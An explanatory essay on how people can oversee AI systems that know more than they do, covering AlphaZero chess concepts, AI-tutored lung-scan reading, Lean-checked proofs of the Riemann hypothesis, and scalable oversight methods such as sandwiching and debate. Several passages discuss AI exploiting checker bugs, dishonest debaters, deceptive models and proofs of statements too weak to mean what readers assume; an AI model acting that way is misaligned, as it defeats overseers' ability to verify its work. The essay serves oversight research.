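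One of the concepts shows how much the players had to work out for themselves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The position looks almost the same, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. In another puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn away from its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

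Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two plans have in common. A player might therefore learn to use the concept without being able to explain it. That could be enough to win games, but an overseer often has to give a reason for rejecting an output.

The preprint also discusses a concept that a player failed to learn, in which AlphaZero favored space over material and king safety. Strong players have spent decades learning to protect both, and Schut and colleagues suggest that such principles bias which ideas people consider. If so, the chunks that qualify an expert to learn a new concept can also hinder that learning, as in the Einstellung effect. But this explanation came after the result, and established habits can't fully explain the failure. The queen sacrifice and the pawn push also break the usual rules about material and king safety, and the player who studied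 them improved. Overthinking or a harder set of puzzles could also explain a failure on four puzzles.

### Novices learning to read lung scans

Unlike the chess study, experiments in a Chinese teaching hospital had control groups. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, taught 576 medical trainees to tell cancerous lung nodules from harmless ones on CT scans. Radiologists already know how to do this, so the experiments show how well an AI system can teach novices, but not whether it can teach people anything new to the field.

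All the trainees attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In the AI version of the workshop, each scan came with an outline of the nodule, the estimated probability of cancer and seven measured features, such as the nodule's volume and density. The trainees then judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established which nodules were cancerous, and the AI system judged 25 of the 30 correctly.

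The first study split 336 trainees into four groups, which had the AI's help in the workshop, while judging the scans, at both stages or at neither. In the second study, with 240 new trainees, one group's workshop showed only the outline and the probability, without the measured features. Another group trained without AI, had the AI's full help on the first 15 scans and then lost it. The second study's scores below cover only the last 15 scans, which everyone judged without help.

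| Study | Help from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 67.8% |
| 1 | In the workshop only | 71.0% |
| 1 | While judging scans only | 75.5% |
| 1 | Both | 81.3% |
| 2 | None | 77.8% |
| 2 | In the workshop only, without the measured features | 82.4% |
| 2 | On the first 15 scans only | 87.7% |

Training with the AI raised unaided accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in the first study, or about one more correct scan in 30. In the second study, where people trained without the measured features, the gain was 4.7 points. He and colleagues describe this gain as the smaller one, but in percentage points it was larger. The two studies used different scans for scoring, and the second had no group that trained with the full display, so these results don't show how much the features add to accuracy. Apparently people can learn a good deal just from seeing cases beside reliable estimates,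 much as the grandmasters learned from positions and moves.

The features may have helped people judge their own reliability. In the first study, trainees who had seen them were better calibrated afterwards, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. In the second study, people who trained without the features were no better calibrated than the control group. An overseer needs to be well calibrated to know when to refer a case to someone else.

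It is unclear whether the training helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Among trainees who had the AI's help while judging scans, those who had also trained with it accepted more of its correct verdicts (84.5% against 77.2%) but rejected its wrong verdicts no more often (65.5% against 66.7%). He and colleagues found an advantage when they counted the AI as predicting cancer only at a probability of 95% or more. Under that rule, however, a displayed probability of 80% counts as a verdict of "harmless", so a trainee who disagreed with that verdict might just have been following the number on the screen.

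Learning from the same AI may also lead people to make the same mistakes. If trainees who had trained with the AI in the first study had voted in committees of three, the majority would have been right 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their errors had been independent. This gap was slightly larger than for trainees who never had AI help.

The gain after the AI was withdrawn is the most encouraging result, because other research has found the opposite. He et al. cite an experiment in which students who had used a chatbot for complete maths solutions did worse once they lost access. They suggest that the trainees kept learning because they could compare the AI's answer with the scan, which stayed in view, and because the best performers won money. A physician with a long queue of prescriptions may have less reason to check the AI's answer against the evidence.

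### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts with puzzles instead of naming them. Hewitt and colleagues think people will eventually need new words for them, because people associate existing words with their old meanings. If researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", they may assume that it responds to what people mean by sentiment. With a new label, they would be more likely to check. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that a useful word has to be general enough to use often but specific enough to inform the listener, and that the learner must be able to understand its meaning.

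They demonstrate one way to create such words in a language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word $w$, put it into prompts and collect pairs of responses, one preferred ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$). They then adjust only the new word's embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

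Here $x$ is the prompt and $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model favours the preferred response. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Two of the researchers' three examples teach human concepts to the model. Google's Gemma model never met the length requirements in their test prompts, but with a new word for "ensure" it often did. Another new word made its answers more varied. The third example is meant to teach people a concept from the model. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely not good. On average, Gemma scored the "extremely good" kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good"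 kind 3.2.

A person reading those responses might learn that Gemma favors rich language and disfavors refusals, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether anyone did. They also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. As in the experiments with imaginary aliens, a new name may only give readers more to process until they have learned the pattern it names.

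Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words might do the same job as a new word, but say that people would struggle to think and talk about houses if they had to describe one every time. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe their new words, then put each description into a prompt to see whether it produced the same behaviour as the word. Some descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. A description can therefore pass this test on a model even if it means nothing to a person.

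### Models as teachers

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people in conversation. The model would keep track of what the learner knows, volunteer clarifications and correct misunderstandings, while the learner builds an understanding of how the model works. This goes further than tailoring an explanation once, because the model can use each of the learner's answers to choose what to teach next.

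Kim and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical chess tutor. The tutor might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, then set puzzles that lead step by step to a concept only the machine has. To test the player, the researchers would show new positions, ask the player to guess whether the concept applies to each, and compare the guesses with the machine's answers. If the machine can't supply answers, they would measure results, such as the player's rating.

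*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that a conversation's outcome depends on the path it takes, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. It also warns that a fluent explanation may be unfaithful. Kim and colleagues expect tests with people to be expensive, so they suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development. They also suggest having the tutor write a summary at the end, so that people can compare what they learned.

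For oversight, the bigger difficulty is that the system doing the teaching may be the one under review. A model that has learned to lower the apixaban dose for everyone over 80 could, without being deceptive, teach that rule to the physician who is supposed to catch the error. Kim and colleagues point out that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior. They say their approach suits cooperative models, and that directly inspecting a model's internals may be better where the stakes are high or the model may deceive people. But they also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, since a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the changes.

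### How long the lessons last

Developers may replace a model before its overseers have finished learning about it. How much that matters depends on what they learned. If a pattern of blood results really predicts bleeding, it will do so whichever system a hospital uses, just as the bishop move to g5 is still good without AlphaZero. But a lesson about which answers Gemma rates as good applies only to Gemma. Researchers would also have to retrain a new word's embedding for a model with different internal representations.

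Suppose training brings a benefit $B$ while the current model is in use, and a share $r$ of that benefit survives each replacement. The total benefit is

$$B\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{B}{1-r}$$

Suppose a physician trains for ten hours, reviews 200 recommendations a month and then catches one more error in every 100 reviews. If the hospital replaces the model every six months and none of the benefit carries over, the physician catches 12 extra errors, which works out to 50 minutes of training per error. If 80% of the remaining benefit carries over at each replacement, the physician eventually catches 60, at ten minutes per error. With a new model every two months, the training time per error rises to two and a half hours if nothing carries over and 30 minutes if 80% does. These figures are invented, and they leave out the work of finding the concept and preparing the lesson.

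A hospital should therefore spend most of its training time on knowledge about patients, and leave the quirks of each model to the few people who audit it. It should also confirm any new concept before teaching it. A chess program can test an idea by playing out the position. The pattern of blood results might only reflect which patients doctors chose to test, so the hospital would need to check that the pattern predicts bleeding in new patients. Otherwise the cardiologist could learn the system's mistake and lose her ability to catch it.

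## Computer-checked proofs that no mathematician can yet follow

In mathematics, a computer can confirm an argument before anybody has understood it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed that the proof was correct. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

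Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer along the number line at a predictable average rate, and the hypothesis implies that their actual distribution never strays too far from it, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Riemann expressed this through the zeta function $\zeta$, which turns one complex number into another. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is

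$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Every zero of the function, apart from the well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, lies on one vertical line. A number theorist can read this statement in seconds, but reading the proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

### What Lean checks

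Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People rarely attempt this by hand because it takes too many steps. With Lean, it goes roughly like this:

1. A person or an AI system writes a precise statement of the theorem, using definitions from Mathlib where possible. Mathlib holds more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
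2. The person or AI system writes a proof, which can cite any theorem in the library.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel compares every step with fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

The kernel applies the same rules to a clumsy proof as to an elegant one, so a million unnecessary steps only add computing time.

The kernel itself could contain a mistake. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some mathematicians worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had never seen one do so unless asked to. He responded by writing con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

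Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The answers for the Riemann proof come from the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it | People who know the subject and Lean |
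| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it | A powerful computer |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's version | A computer |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it | A computer |

### Why specialists are novices here

This proof contains every logical step a reader could need, and someone who knows Lean could follow many of its lines one at a time, but nobody can follow the whole. A version in ordinary language runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

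These proofs are hard to follow partly because they are long, but also because their steps are unfamiliar. A mathematician who reads "by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality" in a journal article recalls a familiar chunk. Alpöge's library is nearly seven times the size of Mathlib and must contain a huge number of intermediate results that nobody has seen before. Their names don't help a number theorist, just as new concepts didn't help the people reading rules about aliens. Chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random, and specialists may lose much of theirs when an argument isn't arranged in patterns they know.

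AI systems seem to arrange proofs differently from people. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, they gave the model only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite, then compared its citations with those in a standard English translation of Euclid.

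| Measure | Euclid | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in all 465 proofs | 1,889 | about 3,600 to over 4,900 |
| Share of citations that go to definitions and axioms | 13% | about 40% |
| Average words per proof | 314 | 375 to 702 |

To compare two proofs that cite the sets $A$ and $B$, they divided the number of shared citations by the number of different citations in total:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

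If Euclid cites three results and a model cites the same three plus three more, their overlap score is 0.5. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 with one another but 0.37 with Euclid. Different models were also generally closer to one another than to Euclid, so the pattern isn't only due to runs of one model resembling each other. Li and colleagues call the models' style "building from the ground up". The models often spelled out steps that Euclid had already chunked into an earlier theorem.

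Some of this difference may come from the instructions. The models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid left many definitions uncited, so a more explicit human author might have scored closer to the models. Li and colleagues report that the style persisted when they changed the prompt. They didn't ask anyone to read the proofs, so the study can't show how much harder the models' style is to follow.

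About 68% of Opus's proofs took the same route as Euclid's at a different level of detail, so an editor might only need to regroup the steps to make them readable. But the models took a different route more often when the proposition was hard. Across the Opus runs, the share of different routes rose from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. Regrouping may therefore be least useful for hard propositions, which are the ones people most want explained.

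The Riemann proof also crosses many fields. Terence Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of two large areas of modern mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure its breadth with Claude's help. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to them. The Riemann proof scored highest on both his measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields.

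Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic. He also sorted the steps of two of the other proofs more roughly, by file name. Claude had to write out any background that Mathlib lacked, while a human author could have cited it, so some of the 12 fields may reflect gaps in the library. Whatever the exact count, a specialist in one of these fields may be close to a novice in the next, and dividing the proof among specialists would leave the links between fields to somebody else.

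Even Alpöge is still absorbing the mathematics that the proof draws on, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*. As far as mathematicians can tell, Zador writes, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, so the obstacle doesn't seem to be a machine concept that people lack, like those in AlphaZero's chess. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof's length is unnecessary. It may contain a much shorter proof that number theorists could learn in the usual way.

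### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), distinguishes a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can understand, share and reuse. Enormous logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write one without first understanding why the theorem was true. They hold that a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible, so an AI system that supplies only a logical proof has given an answer but not a solution.

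De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* also argues that a proof is special because a reader can, in principle, check it alone without taking anyone's word for the result. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann proof because con-leche accepted it has to trust con-leche. But the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on work in other fields that they haven't checked.

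Hales puts reliability first. He values the consistency of mathematics and the support it gives to science, and a formal check protects both. An argument that people can read may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician published a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

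A checked result can also be useful before anyone understands it. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those conclusions now hold, and nobody had to read the 17 million lines to establish them. On this view, explaining the proof is separate work that can come later. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for that work, so that a compelling new explanation would earn the sort of recognition new proofs have earned in the past.

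Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that people can cleanly separate answers from understanding. He argues that someone who lacks the relevant understanding can't work out what to ask. This is the most important objection for oversight, because a computer can check only the statement that somebody thought to give it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean check secures certainty, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to others explaining the new ideas. They differ over how much credit an unexplained result deserves. An overseer can leave that question open and ask whether a decision requires certainty or an explanation. The check is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but not for someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem.

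### Digesting a machine's result

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the field's standard theory. AI has greatly sped up the first two, but the later stages still depend on human experts. Tao warns of "proof indigestion" if proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them.

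Better AI writing would only partly solve this. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the new ideas. He also thinks a proof can be too polished, because making every step look equally easy removes signals that readers use. Human authors who struggle with a step usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even after a formal check.

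A smaller machine result shows what digestion involves. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near a point. If it is never zero, the map can be reversed close to any given point. The conjecture was that such a map can then be reversed everywhere. In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions:

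$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 at every point, yet three different inputs give the same output:

$$F\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right) = F\left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right) = F\left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right) = \left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right)$$

Nobody can reverse the map from that output, because there is no way to tell which input it came from. Anyone can confirm the three values with school arithmetic, and a mathematician can check the determinant with a short calculation.

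Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the formula nevertheless looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and here they are all zero. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so finding the formula by a lucky guess would be extremely unlikely.

Tao rewrote the example so that it depended on fewer coincidences. He replaced the condition on the determinant with an equivalent one, that no two points very close together share an output. He also moved the problem from ordinary three-dimensional space to a curved shape in five dimensions, which polynomial changes of variable can turn back into ordinary space. He then looked for a map on that shape under which some distant points share an output but nearby points don't. A few remarkable coincidences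 remained, as he acknowledges, but an expert can think about points sharing an output much more easily than about 1,329 cancellations.

The digested version suits particular readers. Someone else had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao wanted an account that used relatively little algebraic geometry. The apixaban patient's son would do better with the original formula, because he could check the three outputs with a calculator but would get nothing from a five-dimensional shape. So the form that is easiest to verify may be the least helpful for understanding.

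The Riemann proof will take far longer to digest than the counterexample, which fits on three lines. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results from the same day by how well people had digested them, and placed the Riemann proof last. He notes that mathematicians have a human author to talk to, which helps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the work to take years, according to Torres. The work has begun, and on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for the talk on which Plus Maths based *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

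### What an overseer must still understand

Suppose that a developer wants a formal proof that the prescribing system follows the apixaban rule. The statement could be

$$\text{dose} = 2.5 \iff [\text{age} \ge 80] + [\text{weight} \le 60] + [\text{creatinine} \ge 1.5] \ \ge\ 2$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. If a checker accepted a proof of this for every possible patient, the general physician wouldn't need to follow the system's code or its reasoning. He wouldn't need to check the arithmetic for each patient either.

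But if somebody typed 1.3 instead of 1.5, the checker could accept a valid proof and the 83-year-old woman would still get the wrong dose. Even the correct version leaves out itraconazole, the antifungal drug that requires halving the dose. The cardiologist would notice both problems if she read the statement. A formal proof therefore still requires her expertise, but she can apply it once, to a single line, instead of to every prescription.

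Reading a formal statement takes care even when it is short. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers greater than zero:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \ \Rightarrow\ a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ makes it false. People would discover this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof, which proves less than people think. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily assume so.

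The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because experts had vetted its statement in advance. Alpöge's library also proves a generalised version, whose statement comes from the library rather than from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests such statements by removing one clause at a time to see which unwanted cases get in. An overseer could test the dosing rule in the same way by trying patients just above and below each cut-off. Other statements are much longer. Reading one for the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, would mean checking about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have done so carefully.

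A successful check also covers only the code, not any explanation that comes with it. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof accompanying the result doesn't match the written proof. A mathematician could study the paper, see that the result had been checked by computer, and wrongly conclude that the written argument was sound.

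Most questions about an AI system's conduct can't yet be put in this form. The dosing rule works because the FDA has reduced it to three numbers. Nobody has written a comparable definition of an honest explanation, or of fair pressure on a frightened patient who refuses treatment. A developer could replace "honest" with something a computer can check, such as whether the explanation includes every input that changed the dose. But an explanation could pass that test and still mislead the patient, and only someone who understood both the medicine and the patient would notice.

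## Judging AI answers without knowing the subject

The cardiologist can judge a formal statement of the dosing rule because she knows the medicine. For many other questions, an overseer has no rule or proof to check and no specialist to ask. Researchers therefore study whether people who don't know a subject can still get reliable answers from an AI system that performs better on it than they do. They test methods for doing this on questions that somebody else can answer, so they can tell whether the methods worked.

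### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. The model sits between two groups of people, because it knows more about the task than the non-experts and less than the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Non-experts work with the model, using the oversight method that the researchers want to test. They can't ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written.
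2. They stop when they are convinced that the model's answers are reliable.
3. Experts grade the result and compare it with what they could have got from the model themselves.
4. The researchers improve the method and try again.

The aim is a method reliable enough that non-experts succeed on the first attempt without experts correcting them. People could then try it on questions no expert can answer. To test the prescribing system this way, a hospital could ask people with no medical training to get correct apixaban doses from it without seeing the FDA label, then have cardiologists grade the doses. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to software, with experts judging how well a document produced under a non-expert's supervision matches what that person wanted.

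The result can be expressed as the share of the expertise gap that the method closes. If $A$ is the proportion of correct answers,

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{A_{\text{assisted}} - A_{\text{unaided}}}{A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{unaided}}}$$

If non-experts score 50% unaided and 70% with the model, and experts score 90%, the method closes half of the 40-point gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) calls this ratio "performance gap recovered" and uses it in experiments where a weak model replaces the non-experts.

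Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people just chatted with a language model. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a short story of roughly 5,000 words. That task tests the effect of limited time more than limited expertise.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
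| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Each column is based on four people and 100 questions per condition. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group who had done better unaided than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, and no overseer can count on getting that feedback.

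### Help without checking

People can close much of the gap without checking any of the model's answers. The exam questions had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%. The model was also right 57% of the time when asked directly. If it did equally well on the questions this person didn't know, and they accepted its answer to each one instead of guessing, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman's participants scored.

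*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and suggests that something like this may have happened. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but the pattern doesn't suggest that careful questioning raised the scores. Any advantage from pooling what people and models know will also shrink as models learn the facts that people now contribute.

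A sandwiching experiment should report how well people would do by always following the model. If non-experts score 50%, experts 90% and the model 75%, a method that raises non-experts to 70% closes half the gap with experts, but the non-experts would still score higher by always following the model.

### How debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Suppose two copies of a model debate the 83-year-old woman's dose, with her son as the judge.

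1. One copy argues for 2.5 mg and the other for 5 mg.
2. Each writes an opening argument. The first says that the woman meets two of the three criteria, because she is over 80 and has raised creatinine.
3. Each reads the other's argument and attacks the step it considers weakest. The second copy accepts the point about age and disputes only the creatinine.
4. The first copy has to defend that step, so it divides it into smaller claims: her creatinine is 1.3, the cut-off is 1.3, and she therefore meets the criterion.
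5. The second copy accepts her test result and says that the cut-off is 1.5.
6. The son rules on the cut-off, which settles the dose. If developers are using debate for training, they reward the winner.

The method relies on its being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. It could help a judge who lacks chunks because the opponents do the searching. An argument with 24 facts is far too much for a novice to hold in mind, but the son has to consider only the one claim that the debaters still dispute. If every exchange halves the disputed part of an argument with $N$ steps, the number of exchanges needed to reach a single step is

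$$\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$$

This gives 5 exchanges for 24 steps and 25 for 17 million, the number of lines in the Riemann proof. The calculation assumes that the honest debater can always tell which half contains the mistake. A dishonest debater might write a persuasive argument that is hard to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a newer version, prover-estimator debate, meant to reduce this risk.

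Debate fails when even the smallest step takes domain expertise to judge. Anyone can see that 1.3 is less than 1.5. The son can't tell from the debate which cut-off is right, but he could look it up. Suppose instead that the first copy argues that this woman is so frail that she would bleed on the full dose, regardless of the label. The other copy disagrees, and they narrow the dispute to whether her bruises and two recent falls amount to a serious risk. A cardiologist would compare her with hundreds of earlier patients. The son can't do that, and dividing the claim further would only give him smaller questions that he can't answer either.

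Debate can spare a judge from holding a long argument in mind, but it can't give the judge an expert's ability to recognise patterns. Similarly, the small models that checked other models' reasoning could follow algebra but missed false statements about science. A judge who is stuck on the last step could pass it to a specialist. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops a way to combine such partial judgements when no single expert can do the whole task.

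### People judging debates on unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

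The non-expert participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns each of no more than 100 words. In a setup called consultancy, another group instead questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

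Two further groups read debates before going on to discuss them. The table shows their answers before any discussion.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with two models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 | 14 |
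| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |

Only the main group's improvement was statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Its 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, because that group happened to start below chance. Combining the three debate groups gives a smaller but more reliable gain, from 48% to 59% accuracy, with 58 people changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong.

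An accuracy of 59% is still low when guessing would give 50%. If experts would have answered every question correctly, debate closed about a fifth of the gap to expert accuracy. The later discussions didn't raise accuracy further, although people became more confident.

Prior beliefs made a large difference to accuracy. In the main group, people who were right about the general topic went from 62% to 70% on the specific question. Those who were wrong about it improved more, from 20% to 44%, but were still below the 50% expected from guessing. The debates didn't simply reinforce what people already believed, although neither change was significant by itself and people who start at 20% have more room to improve.

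It is less clear what changed their minds. In the debate about supersonic flights, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other had to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist. A reader who remembered Concorde could decide without weighing the arguments. Some of these debates may therefore have ended on a question that readers could answer from general knowledge, unlike a dispute about frailty and bleeding.

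Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a different question about the same topic. Another 89 people answered one question, read a debate, and then answered a second question. They were right 58% of the time after the debate and 51% before it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use weak language models in place of non-experts. Carro and colleagues also gave the same kind of debates to models. The models already knew most of the facts, so in some runs the researchers told them to hold a general belief that was right in half the cases and wrong in the rest. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

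| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

Debate didn't significantly help any of the three small open models they tested, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%.

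The paper's title is broader than these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about as much with assigned beliefs as people did, but most of the models gained little or nothing, and some became less accurate where people had corrected themselves. When the models started with a wrong general belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

Models differ from non-experts in ways that could explain this. A model without an assigned belief may know too much to stand in for a non-expert, since the five models in the table started at about 85% or more. A model with an assigned belief is playing a role. It was told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may be contradictory for a model. Models' answers also followed their assigned beliefs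 more closely than people's answers followed their real ones. Before the debate, models' answers to the specific question matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

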